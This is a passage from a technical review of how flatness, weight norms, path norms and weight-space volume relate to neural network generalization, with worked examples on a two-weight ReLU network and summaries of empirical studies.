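A direction adds nearly 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is far above λ and nearly 0 if it is far below. In the network b·ReLU(a·x) with λ = 0.01, the soft rank is 0.995 at (1, 1) and 0.9999 at (10, 0.1), so rescaling barely changes it. With λ = 1, the same rescaling changes it from 0.67 to 0.99. Shoham and colleagues reply that exact invariance is unnecessary when training uses weight decay, because the penalty already differs between rescaled copies.

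They prove that, as the amount of data grows, the soft rank determines the expected generalization gap of a calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right. The proof also assumes that the model's errors and confidence are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs.

They trained three small architectures on three image datasets reduced to 7×7 grayscale pixels, and varied the amount of data, weight decay, batch size and learning rate. Across these networks, the correlation with the generalization gap was 0.84 for the soft rank and 0.82 for a related measure based on the determinant, but only 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue. The correlation weakened when the models overfitted or were poorly calibrated.

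The two successful measures are the two that contain λ, which varied by a factor of ten million. Stronger weight decay lowers the soft rank even if the Hessian stays the same, and it often reduces overfitting. Some of the correlation could therefore come from weight decay rather than curvature. The comparison does not include weight decay alone as a baseline. Differences between datasets and architectures could also contribute to the correlation.

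*Rényi Sharpness*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, measures how unevenly curvature is spread over directions. It divides each eigenvalue by their sum to get shares pᵢ and takes the negative of their Rényi entropy:

−log(Σᵢ pᵢ^α)/(1 − α)

The result is high when a few directions account for most of the curvature, and α sets how much weight the largest shares get. Rescaling a whole layer multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same factor, so the layer's value stays the same, but rescaling single neurons can change it.

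The table gives τ between each measure and the gap between test and training loss. Each row compares networks with the same architecture and dataset but different learning rates, optimizers and weight decay. For adaptive sharpness, the table shows the higher τ of two versions.

| Network and data | Rényi, all layers | Adaptive | Fisher–Rao norm | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
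| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.31 | −0.23 | 0.01 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.27 | −0.52 | −0.65 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | −0.11 | −0.67 | −0.54 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | −0.03 | −0.49 | −0.32 |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | 0.83 | 0.26 | −0.70 | −0.76 |

Rényi sharpness is the only one of these measures with a clear positive correlation throughout. One possible reason is that dividing by the sum removes the effect of any uniform drop in curvature as the network becomes more confident. Its correlations are somewhat inflated, because each uses the α that maximized it. Adaptive sharpness also had its radius tuned, but the trace and the Fisher–Rao norm have no parameters to tune.

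The same paper also tested Rényi sharpness as a training penalty, which comes closer to a causal test. On TinyImageNet, ResNet50 reached 63.3% accuracy with the penalty, compared with 59.6% for SGD, 60.7% for SAM and 62.6% for an adaptive version of SAM. In most other tests the gain over the best SAM variant was 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. To save computation, the penalty replaces the Hessian with squared gradients, so the improvement may not come from lower Rényi sharpness.

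### Mismeasurement or dependence on the task

One interpretation of these results is that flatness does matter and earlier studies measured it badly. In its favor, correcting for attention strengthened the correlation for both kinds of transformer that da Silva and colleagues tested, and Rényi sharpness succeeded where older measures failed. Miyagawa adds a theoretical reason to expect a connection. The first layer multiplies its weights by the input, so a small change in the input has the same effect as some small change in the weights. Under squared loss at an exact fit, flatness on the quotient space therefore limits how steeply the output varies around the training inputs:

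(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ K·Flat

This also limits the error on new inputs that lie close enough to the training inputs. But K depends on the first-layer weights and the size of the inputs, so a flatter network does not always have the smaller bound. Miyagawa does not test whether quotient flatness predicts test error.

The other interpretation is that the right amount of flatness depends on the function to be learned. This would explain why the sign differs between ImageNet and MNLI, and why sharpness can rise in networks that make no errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a simple model in which they knew what determined generalization. They found that the right sharpness measure depended heavily on the data. But this view lacks an independent measure of a function's complexity, which Mason-Williams and colleagues leave to future work. Without one, it can explain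 almost any level of sharpness after the fact.

Invariance alone does not determine how a measure correlates with the generalization gap. Rényi sharpness and the Fisher–Rao norm are both unchanged when whole layers are rescaled, yet on TinyImageNet their correlations with the gap are 0.83 and −0.70, respectively. A stronger test of the mismeasurement view would be to fix α in advance and compute Rényi sharpness for the CLIP and BERT models on which the correlation for geodesic sharpness changed sign. A clear positive correlation on both would favor that view.

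Causal evidence is harder to obtain for a corrected measure than for raw sharpness. Rescaling the weights can isolate the effect of raw sharpness because it changes the sharpness without changing the function. This experiment is impossible for a measure that has the same value for all weights computing the same function. On fixed data, anything that changes the measure also changes the function, and the new function may have a different test error for reasons unrelated to flatness.

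## Weight norm under rescaling

Weight norm is easier to compute than flatness because it requires neither data nor a loss. For the network b·ReLU(a·x), the squared Euclidean norm ‖θ‖² = Σᵢ θᵢ² is a² + b². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, but their squared norms are 2 and 100.01. More extreme rescaling raises the norm without limit, so the raw norm fails the first test for a simplicity measure. The norm also depends on the coordinates. In (w, s), the same two settings have squared norms of 1 and about 6.30.

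Permutations, sign flips and rotations of the residual stream preserve lengths, so they don't change the weight norm. Rescaling and the invertible matrices of attention can change the norm even though the network still computes the same function.

Results that build on the norm have the same problem. PAC-Bayesian bounds on test error usually penalize weights far from a reference point. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) points out that rescaled copies of one ReLU network can have arbitrarily different penalties.

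### The smallest norm on an orbit

One repair gives every setting the smallest squared norm found anywhere on its orbit. For a single ReLU neuron there is an exact formula. Let p be the norm of its incoming weights and q the norm of its outgoing weights. Rescaling by c changes their combined squared norm to

c²p² + q²/c² = (cp − q/c)² + 2pq

The square is never negative, and it is zero when c = √(q/p). The minimum squared norm is therefore 2pq, reached when the incoming and outgoing norms are equal. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, give a version of this argument and credit it to Neyshabur and colleagues. At (10, 0.1) the best factor is 0.1, which leads back to (1, 1) and a squared norm of 2.

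Only one rescaling factor c minimizes the weight norm. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) uses this to show that adding a squared-norm penalty to the loss removes the rescaling symmetry at the minimum, because every rescaled copy has a higher penalty.

With one hidden layer, each neuron can be balanced separately, and the minimum is the sum of 2pq over the neurons. In deeper networks, a weight between two hidden neurons is outgoing for one and incoming for the other, so balancing one neuron can unbalance its neighbor. The minimum then has no simple formula, but the squared norm is a convex function of the logarithms of the scaling factors, so repeatedly balancing the neurons one at a time approaches the minimum.

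The smallest norm under rescaling is the same for rescaled copies of a network, but it can differ between other sets of weights that compute the same function. For example, two neurons that each have incoming weight 1 cancel if their outgoing weights are 1 and −1, so the network computes zero. Their smallest norm under rescaling is 4, while a network with all weights at zero computes the same function and has norm 0.

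Theiss and colleagues avoid this by minimizing over their larger catalogue of symmetries for one hidden layer. For the neurons that share a boundary q, let β_q be the sum of their outgoing weight vectors, each multiplied by the norm of that neuron's incoming weights and bias. The smallest squared norm, with biases counted, is

2 Σ_q ‖β_q‖

The two canceling neurons share a boundary and their total is 0, as it should be. The formula holds only if the neurons that produce the kinks can also produce the remaining linear function. The function f(x) = x violates this condition because it has no kinks. The formula would give 0, but a ReLU network has to build the function as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which has a squared weight norm of 4.

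### Path norms

The other standard repair, which also goes back to Neyshabur and colleagues, uses the products of weights along paths. A path runs from an input through one neuron in each layer to an output. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its incoming weights by c and divides its outgoing weights by c, so the product along each path stays the same. The L1 path norm is the sum of the absolute values of these products over all paths, and the L2 path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The two-weight network has one path, with product ab, so both norms are 1 at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1). Permuting neurons within a layer only reorders the paths, so it also leaves both norms unchanged.

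A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 neurons and 10 outputs has about a trillion paths, but nobody has to list them. For the L1 norm, it is enough to replace every weight by its absolute value, feed in an input of all ones and add up the outputs. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended the definition to networks with biases, skip connections and pooling, though not to attention. For networks with a single output, they show that the L1 path norm limits how steeply the function can vary:

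|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ (L1 path norm) · (largest difference in any input coordinate)

With one input, one hidden layer and no biases, the L1 path norm is exactly half the smallest squared norm that rescaling can reach. In deeper fully connected networks with one output and no biases, it is the smallest value that rescaling can give another common measure, the product of the layers' norms (here the largest row sum of absolute weights in each layer). Minimizing over rescalings seems to matter in practice. Gonon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the product without this minimization correlated negatively with generalization error, while the path norm correlated positively.

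In large networks, however, the L1 path norm is enormous. Gonon and colleagues used it to bound test error and evaluated the bound on ResNets trained on ImageNet. For ResNet18, the bound would be informative only if the path norm were about 10 or less.

| Network | L1 path norm | L2 path norm | L4 path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.3×10³⁰ | 250 | 7.2×10⁻⁶ |
| ResNet34 | too large for 32-bit numbers | 110 | 4.9×10⁻⁶ |
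| ResNet50 | too large for 32-bit numbers | 2.0×10⁸ | 6.7×10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet101 | too large for 32-bit numbers | 2.9×10⁹ | 3.0×10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet152 | too large for 32-bit numbers | 8.9×10¹⁰ | 1.5×10⁻⁴ |

The L1 path norm is so large because it counts every path as if all neurons were active at once and no two paths canceled. Pruning weights reduced the norm of ResNet18 to about 10¹⁷ after 19 rounds. For the first 11 rounds, the pruned network was more accurate on test images than the original, so the task does not require a path norm of 10³⁰.

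The table also shows that the choice of exponent can reverse a ranking of networks, even though all of these norms are invariant under rescaling. From ResNet50 to ResNet152, the L2 norm rises with depth and the L4 norm falls.

The same products can measure the distance between two networks. The ordinary distance between weight settings, like the norm, depends on scaling, so rescaling one network can move it arbitrarily far from the other. In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) instead add up the absolute differences between the two networks' path products. This distance is 0 between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). They prove that it limits how far the outputs can differ on any input, provided no weight has opposite signs in the two networks. The condition is necessary because the settings (1,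 1) and (−1, −1) have the same path product but compute max(x, 0) and min(x, 0).

### Attention and the nuclear norm

For attention without rotary position encoding, the smallest norm on an orbit again has an exact formula, in terms of the product M = W_Q·W_Kᵀ of the query and key weights. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, use the classical result that, over all pairs of matrices with this product,

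min ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²) = ‖M‖_*

Here ‖M‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of M. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along certain perpendicular directions. The proof has three steps:

1. Write M = USVᵀ, where S is diagonal and holds the singular values, and the columns of U and V are perpendicular with length 1. The nuclear norm is then the trace of S = UᵀW_Q·W_KᵀV.
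2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this trace is at most ‖W_Q‖·‖W_K‖, which is at most ½(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²).
3. The choice W_Q = U√S and W_K = V√S has the product M and turns both inequalities into equalities.

If the query weights are the 2×2 identity matrix and the key weights are diagonal with entries 4 and 1, half their total squared norm is 9.5. Shifting a common factor from the keys to the queries lowers this to √2·√17 ≈ 5.83. Allowing any invertible matrix in place of the common factor lowers it to 5, the nuclear norm of the product of the two weight matrices. This minimum is reached when both matrices are diagonal with entries 2 and 1. The same reasoning applies to the value and output weights.

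In a head with rotary encoding, the nuclear norm of W_Q·W_Kᵀ is generally lower than the minimum that rescaling can reach. The remaining symmetry can only rotate and scale each pair of columns as a unit, and rotation does not change a norm. The minimum is therefore the sum, over the pairs, of the query norm times the key norm. With a single pair, the example above stays at 5.83.

When M has a small nuclear norm, it often has low rank, which means that the head compares few independent features of two positions. But halving M halves its nuclear norm without changing its rank, so the norm measures the strength of the comparisons as well as their number.

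### Networks with normalization layers

Taking the smallest norm on an orbit does not work for weights that feed into batch normalization. Their norm has no effect on the function, so it can be shrunk toward 0 whatever the network computes. The repaired measure therefore fails the third test, because it gives these weights the value 0 in every network.

Their length does affect training. If L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c, differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

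∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c

At weights ten times longer, the gradient is a tenth as long. A gradient step then moves the weights a tenth as far, and because the vector is ten times longer, its direction turns by only about a hundredth of the angle. Since only the direction affects the function, the effective step size is

η/‖w‖²

where η is the learning rate. The optimizer AdamW, common for language models, divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size, which cancels the change in gradient length. Its effective step size is therefore closer to η/‖w‖. In their review of earlier work, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, list control of the effective step size among the functions of weight decay.

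A path norm can still describe such a network after training, because the mean and standard deviation are then fixed. Dividing the incoming weights by the standard deviation gives an ordinary layer. If the original weights had been c times larger, the standard deviation would have been too, so the quotient would be the same.

### What a small norm means for the function

To turn the norm into a property of the function alone, one can minimize over all weight settings, and networks of any width, that compute it. Savarese and colleagues solved this problem for functions of one input and networks with one hidden layer, without counting the biases. Half the smallest squared norm is

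R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total amount by which the slope changes. For a function made of straight pieces, it is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at the kinks. The second term covers functions such as f(x) = x, which has no kinks but has slope 1 at both ends, so R(f) = 2. For max(x, 0), R(f) = 1, which agrees with the squared norm of 2 at (1, 1).

A small norm in this sense means that the function's slope changes little in total, not that the function has few linear pieces. One kink that raises the slope by 4 adds as much to the norm as four kinks that each raise it by 1. When the function has to pass through given data points, we can achieve the smallest norm by joining neighboring points with straight lines and choosing suitable slopes beyond the outermost points, but other functions can have the same norm. Savarese and colleagues trained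 networks with 20 and 100 hidden neurons to fit the same ten points under a small norm penalty. Both reached the minimum, R(f) = 4.35, with visibly different functions.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie et al., 2019) extends the result to several inputs, where the formula involves higher derivatives of the function and its integrals over planes. Squeezing a bump to a tenth of its width at the same height multiplies the squared weight norm needed to represent it by ten. Sufficiently smooth functions need only a finite norm, but the smoothness that guarantees this increases with the number of inputs.

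These results give "small norm" a definite meaning, but only for one architecture and one way of measuring the weights. Several choices change the ranking of functions:

- **Squares or absolute values.** Using the sum of the absolute weights, a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight costs 2√(|ab|) instead of 2|ab|. One kink of size 4 then costs 4, while four kinks of size 1 cost 8.
- **Biases.** If the norm includes them, ReLU(x − 3) costs 2√10 ≈ 6.3 instead of 2, so shifting a function sideways makes it more or less simple.
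- **Weights or activity.** Theiss and colleagues also study a rule that replaces the incoming weights and biases by the neurons' activity on chosen inputs. If the only input is 1, max(x, 0) still costs 2, but the cost of min(x, 0) can fall arbitrarily close to 0, because its neuron is inactive.

Depth has an even larger effect. Ongie and colleagues consider a pyramid-shaped function of two inputs, max(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, 0). Representing it with one hidden layer requires an infinite norm, even at unlimited width. With two hidden layers, a network can compute |x₁| + |x₂| in the first and the outer maximum in the second, for a squared norm of 9, not counting biases. The steep ramp ReLU(100·x₁) has a smallest squared norm of 200 with one hidden layer and, with the slope shared equally among three weights, 3·100^(2/3) ≈ 65 with two. By this measure, the ramp is simpler than the pyramid with one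 hidden layer but more complex with two.

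## Volume in weight space and the probability of a function

Volume measures how much of weight space produces a given behavior. Unlike flatness and norm, which describe one setting of the weights at a time, volume can cover every setting that computes a function, including the copies that symmetries create. But ordinary volume is infinite for ReLU networks, so this approach needs a finite measure of size.

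### Why plain volume is infinite

Dinh and colleagues prove this by rescaling. They consider the largest connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays less than ε above its value at the minimum. The hidden layer has n₁ incoming and n₂ outgoing weights, and at least one weight in each group is nonzero.

1. The loss changes continuously, so the region contains a small box around the minimum.
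2. Rescaling the layer by α turns this box into another with the same losses. It stretches n₁ directions by α and shrinks n₂ directions by α, so it multiplies the volume by α^(n₁−n₂).
3. If n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes the volume as large as desired. The boxes for all the values in between connect the new box to the old one.
4. If n₁ and n₂ are equal, every box has the same volume. A large enough α moves the box clear of its old position, and repeating the step gives an endless row of separate, equally large boxes in one connected region.

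The network b·ReLU(a·x) has n₁ = n₂ = 1. With ε = 0.005, its loss ½(ab − 1)² is low enough when ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. For a given a, the allowed values of b span a length of 0.2/a, so the area between a = 1 and a = A is

∫ 0.2/a da = 0.2·ln A

Each tenfold increase in a adds another 0.46 to the area, without end.

Unused inputs are another cause, besides rescaling. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) compared networks on handwritten digits and found that several pixels are never used. The weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the comparison.

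Even when a region's volume is finite, it depends on the coordinates. Changing coordinates from θ to ψ = φ(θ) multiplies the volume of a small region around θ by |det J|, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of φ. In the two-weight network, replacing a with u = a³ and keeping b gives a factor of 3a², which is 3 at (1, 1) and 300 at (10, 0.1). Two small squares of equal area around these settings therefore differ in area by a factor of about 100 in the new coordinates.

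### Replacing volume with probability

The volume of a region of weight space can be infinite, so researchers usually replace volume with a probability measure. Most choose the initialization distribution, which is the distribution of the random weights at the start of training. The size of a region is then the probability that random initial weights fall inside it, which is at most 1.

The probability of a function doesn't depend on the coordinates if the measure is converted along with the weights. When a change of coordinates multiplies a small volume by |det J|, the probability density there is divided by |det J|, so the probability is unchanged. It still depends on the choice of measure, just as flatness depends on the choice of metric.

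The choice of weight distribution can strongly affect comparisons between functions. If the weights a and b are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability that both are positive and the slope ab is within 0.1 of 1 is about 1.3%. The probability that both are positive and the slope is within 0.1 of 3 is about 0.11%, so the smaller slope is 12 times as likely. With a standard deviation of 2, the probabilities are 1.2% and 0.49%, so the smaller slope is only 2.5 times as likely.

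Capping the weights at R has a similar effect. If a and b are uniform between 0 and R, slopes near 1 are 1.31 times as likely as slopes near 3 when R = 10, and 1.09 times as likely when R = 1,000. The ratio approaches 1 as R grows, so the preference for small slopes in this network comes entirely from how the measure limits the weights.

### Estimating a basin from the Hessian

A quick estimate of the volume around a minimum treats the loss as a quadratic bowl. Along a direction with curvature hᵢ, the loss reaches a tolerance T at a distance of √(2T/hᵢ). The low-loss region is an ellipsoid with these radii, and its volume is

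V = Vₙ·(2T)^(n/2) / √(det H)

where n is the number of weights and Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Halving any eigenvalue multiplies the estimate by √2, whether the eigenvalue is 100 or a millionth. The trace, by contrast, barely registers the small eigenvalues.

If any eigenvalue is zero, the determinant is zero and the estimate is infinite. A common fix is to add a constant c to every eigenvalue, which is also what weight decay does to the Hessian. In the two-weight network with T = 0.005 and c = 0.01, the estimated area is 0.22 at (1, 1) and 0.031 at (10, 0.1), so the estimate is finite but not invariant. In large networks, it also depends heavily on c, because most eigenvalues are close to zero and become approximately c.

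Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, counts the dimensions of the set of weights that fit the data rather than measuring its volume. If a network has N weights, one output and k training examples, each example removes at most one dimension, so the set usually has at least N − k dimensions. It can have more than N − k if the gradients of the outputs on different examples are linearly dependent.

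The two-weight network shows how this happens. If we add a second example, the input 2 with correct output 2, then N − k = 0, which suggests isolated solutions, but every setting with ab = 1 still fits. The output gradients on the two examples are (b, a) and (2b, 2a), which are linearly dependent, so the second example adds no constraint. Hebbar argues that such dependence usually arises when a network discards information that distinguishes its inputs, particularly in early layers.

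Hebbar expected that, all else being equal, training would favor solution sets with more dimensions, since they should attract more starting points. His early experiments did not support this. In networks with about 20 weights and 4 training examples, dimension did little to predict which solution training found. With more weights, training became less likely to find solutions whose Hessian had reduced rank. Hebbar names the number of separate solution sets as the most important factor he left out. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on the post, adds that the width of the non-flat directions should also matter greatly once the weights have a probability distribution.

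### Local volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose measure the neighborhood of a trained network without assuming that it is a quadratic bowl. They start at the network's weights and move in a straight line until its behavior has changed by more than a tolerance. The neighborhood consists of all the points that such lines reach, and its probability under the initialization distribution is the local volume. In most of their experiments, the change in behavior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original network's predictions, so the measurement needs inputs but no correct answers.

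Rescaling maps straight lines to straight lines, so it carries one neighborhood exactly onto the other. In the two-weight network, it preserves area, so the plain area of the neighborhood is the same at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). For a neuron with unequal numbers of incoming and outgoing weights, rescaling changes the plain volume.

Measuring volume by probability under the initialization distribution gives finite values even for neighborhoods that extend to infinity, but it assigns different volumes to the regions of equal area in the two-weight network. If a and b start as standard normal variables, the density at (10, 0.1) is about e^(−49), or 5×10⁻²², times the density at (1, 1). The ratio of the two local volumes approaches this number as the tolerance shrinks, even though both points give the same function. The straight lines add another dependence on coordinates because a nonlinear change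 of coordinates bends them, so both the measure and the lines must be converted.

Local volume therefore mixes width with norm. Scherlis and Belrose relate it to a description length, which for a normal distribution with standard deviations σᵢ is, up to a constant,

½·(average of Σᵢ θᵢ²/σᵢ² over the neighborhood) − ln(plain volume)

A network can have a long description because its neighborhood is narrow or because its weights are large.

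The probabilities are extremely small. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that random initial weights would land in the neighborhood of the trained model with a probability of

1 / 10^(3.6×10⁸)

The tolerance is 0.01 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Divided among about 31 million weights, the estimate comes to about 12 decimal digits per weight, more than the roughly 7 that a 32-bit floating-point number stores. Weights that grew well beyond their initial size could explain part of this, because they are improbable under the normal distribution. The estimation method also tends to underestimate volumes.

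For plain volume, the estimate averages rⁿ over randomly sampled directions, where r is the distance to the edge and n is the number of weights. It is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many repetitions, but a typical sample gives far too small a value. With n = 3.4 million, a direction in which the edge is 1% farther away counts about 10^14,700 times as much. Nearly all the volume lies in rare directions that a random sample almost never includes.

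For example, suppose half of an ellipsoid's radii are 1 and half are 100. Its volume depends on the geometric mean of the radii, which is 10, but in a typical random direction the edge is only about 1.4 from the center. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical sample therefore underestimates the volume by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling more often from directions that appear flat, using information that the Adam optimizer already stores. They also show that the estimate has at most a 1/k chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of k, so it works as a lower bound. But we can't tell from lower bounds alone which of two networks has the larger volume, and it is still unclear how close the estimates are to the true volumes.

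### The total probability of a function

Instead of measuring the neighborhood of one network, one can ask how often random weights compute a given function. In their 2021 study of flatness, Zhang and colleagues define this probability as

P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

where p is the initialization density and the bracket equals 1 if θ computes f and 0 otherwise. The integral covers every setting that computes f, so P(f) is the same for all rescaled and permuted copies, as well as for equivalent settings that no known symmetry connects.

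A function with continuous outputs usually has probability zero. For example, the chance of a slope of exactly 1 is zero, which is why the earlier calculation allowed a margin of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by studying classifiers and treating a function as the list of labels it gives to a fixed set of training and test inputs. The probability then depends on those inputs as well as the architecture and the initialization.

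Some functions are far more probable than others. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 million random weight settings for a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4×10³⁸) possible functions with these inputs and output. If all were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly contain no function twice, but some appeared often enough to estimate their probabilities. Among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, the most probable was a constant function, which gives every input the same label.

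A theorem explains why probable functions might generalize. For m randomly drawn training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits them all has

error ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an error of at most 10% if P(f) is at least about 4×10⁻²¹. The theorem holds for any distribution over functions that is fixed before seeing the data, so it gives no reason to prefer the initialization distribution, except that the bound is most useful when P(f) is high for the functions training finds.

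### Counting permuted copies

Local volume covers one copy of a network, while function probability adds up all of them. A layer of 1,000 distinct neurons has 1000! orderings, about 4×10²⁵⁶⁷. Standard initialization treats the neurons of a layer alike, so every copy has the same local volume. If the neighborhoods do not overlap, their total probability is 1000! times that of one copy, which saves

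log₂(1000!) ≈ 8,529 bits

compared with specifying a particular copy. If each neuron has 1,000 incoming weights, this is less than a hundredth of a bit per weight. It also cancels when both networks in a comparison have the same layer sizes and all their neurons are distinct.

The count changes when neurons are redundant. Reordering ten identical neurons leaves the weights unchanged, so the number of copies falls by a factor of 10!, or about 22 bits. Reordering dead neurons changes the weights, but the new weights often lie in the same connected region of settings that compute the function, so they do not add a separate region.

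Redundancy also adds free dimensions, which can matter much more. For example, two ReLU neurons with ten inputs and one output have 22 weights. If a function needs both neurons, only their two scales are free, which leaves 20 constraints. If it needs only one, that neuron's scale is free, and the other neuron can have any ten incoming weights as long as its outgoing weight is zero, which leaves 11 constraints.

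If every constraint must hold to within about 1%, the two volumes are roughly 0.01²⁰ and 0.01¹¹. The volume for the function that needs one neuron is larger by a factor of about 10¹⁸, or 60 bits, whereas the two orderings of the neurons can contribute at most one bit. The learning coefficient replaces this rough count of constraints with an exact exponent.

| Measure | Same for rescaled copies | Same in all coordinates | Permuted copies included |
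|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian estimate with added constant | no | no | one |
| Plain local volume | only if the rescaling preserves volume | no | one |
| Local volume under the initialization measure | no | if the measure and the straight lines are converted | one |
| Function probability | yes | if the measure is converted | all |

### Function probability and generalization

Zhang and colleagues compared the probability of a function, P(f), with flatness on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added varying numbers of mislabeled examples during training to obtain networks that fit the same training data but generalize differently. They could not sample P(f) directly for such large problems, so they approximated it with the distribution for infinitely wide networks.

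The logarithm of P(f) tracked test accuracy closely, while the relation between flatness and accuracy was more scattered. Training with Adam, or with a version of SGD that explicitly seeks flat regions, broke the relation with flatness in several cases but hardly changed the relation with P(f). Flatness also kept increasing during 1,000 further passes through the data after the network had fit every example, although the labels it assigned, and therefore P(f), stayed the same.

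These results favor function probability over flatness, but the test was easy in an important respect. Fitting more wrong labels makes a function both more irregular and less accurate, so almost any reasonable measure of complexity should rank such networks correctly. Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary changes of optimizer or training settings affect generalization much less, and their experiments do not show that P(f) can predict those smaller effects.

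### Comparing training with random search

The volume hypothesis needs more than a correlation, because it also makes a claim about what training finds. Scherlis and Belrose separate the contribution of volume from that of training. For two regions A and B of low-loss weights,

ln[Pr(A)/Pr(B)] = ln[μ(A)/μ(B)] + ln[d(A)/d(B)]

Here Pr is the probability that training ends in a region, μ is the region's probability at initialization, and d is the average factor by which training raises the probability density there. In a restricted form of the hypothesis, the volume term on the right is larger than the density term.

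Random search removes the density term. It draws random weights and keeps only the networks that make no mistakes on the training data. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, 2023) found that this method and other gradient-free searches reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's on small training sets. If so, gradient descent would have little to do with why networks generalize.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the match between SGD and random search to how the SGD runs were initialized. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang's experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and random search 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which uses smaller weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while random search stayed about the same.

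The large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is tiny once the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients are then close to zero, so SGD stops improving the network while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes. Large initial weights do not affect random search, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number does not change which class a ReLU network without biases predicts. The probability of a classification in such networks therefore does not depend on the overall scale of each layer's initial weights, unlike the probability of a slope in the two-weight network.

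Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks generalized better when trained with SGD but not when found by random search. Greater depth hurt generalization about equally under both methods. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the effect of depth to the architecture.

Random search is practical only for tiny datasets. Labels chosen by coin flips would fit 32 two-class images about once in four billion tries. To study more data, researchers use the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It takes a random walk through weight space and moves from one combination to another with probability

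min(1, g(old)/g(new))

where g is the current estimate of the number of settings with that combination. After each step, it raises the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands, which makes the walk less likely to return. Once the walk visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the method to a small network that separates two-dimensional points arranged in spirals. Among settings that made no training errors, those with the largest total volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth.

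Pakman and colleagues used the method to test whether the amount of data explains the conflicting results. They trained networks on up to 600 images, with each weight restricted to +1 or −1. The table shows test accuracy for the smallest of their three architectures. The random-search column gives the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images. Gradient descent here uses the whole training set at each step.

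| Dataset | Training images | Random search | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The gap between random search and training shrinks as the amount of data grows, here and in most of the other cases. Pakman and colleagues conclude that training accounts for much of the generalization on small datasets, while the architecture matters more on larger ones. This agrees with their summary of a study by Yang and colleagues, in which the most common solutions on larger datasets often generalized at least as well as those from SGD.

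The gap could be shrinking partly because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On MNIST, random search makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so its disadvantage grows when measured by the ratio of errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The trend toward equality is therefore real in some cases but depends on the measure, and the experiments use training sets much smaller than ordinary ones.

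Pakman and colleagues also object to volume as a basic explanation. Whether a region generalizes well depends on the test data, so saying that good solutions fill more volume partly restates the fact to be explained. They prefer to start from the distribution over functions that random weights produce, which favors simple functions, and treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of this distribution.

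### Volumes of trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose compared the local volumes of two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. One was poisoned, meaning that its training also rewarded poor performance on a separate set of images. Both fit the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse and ended with the smaller estimated local volume. It had the larger volume for much of training, but the order reversed after about 30,000 steps, around the time its losses on the validation images and on the separate set diverged sharply.

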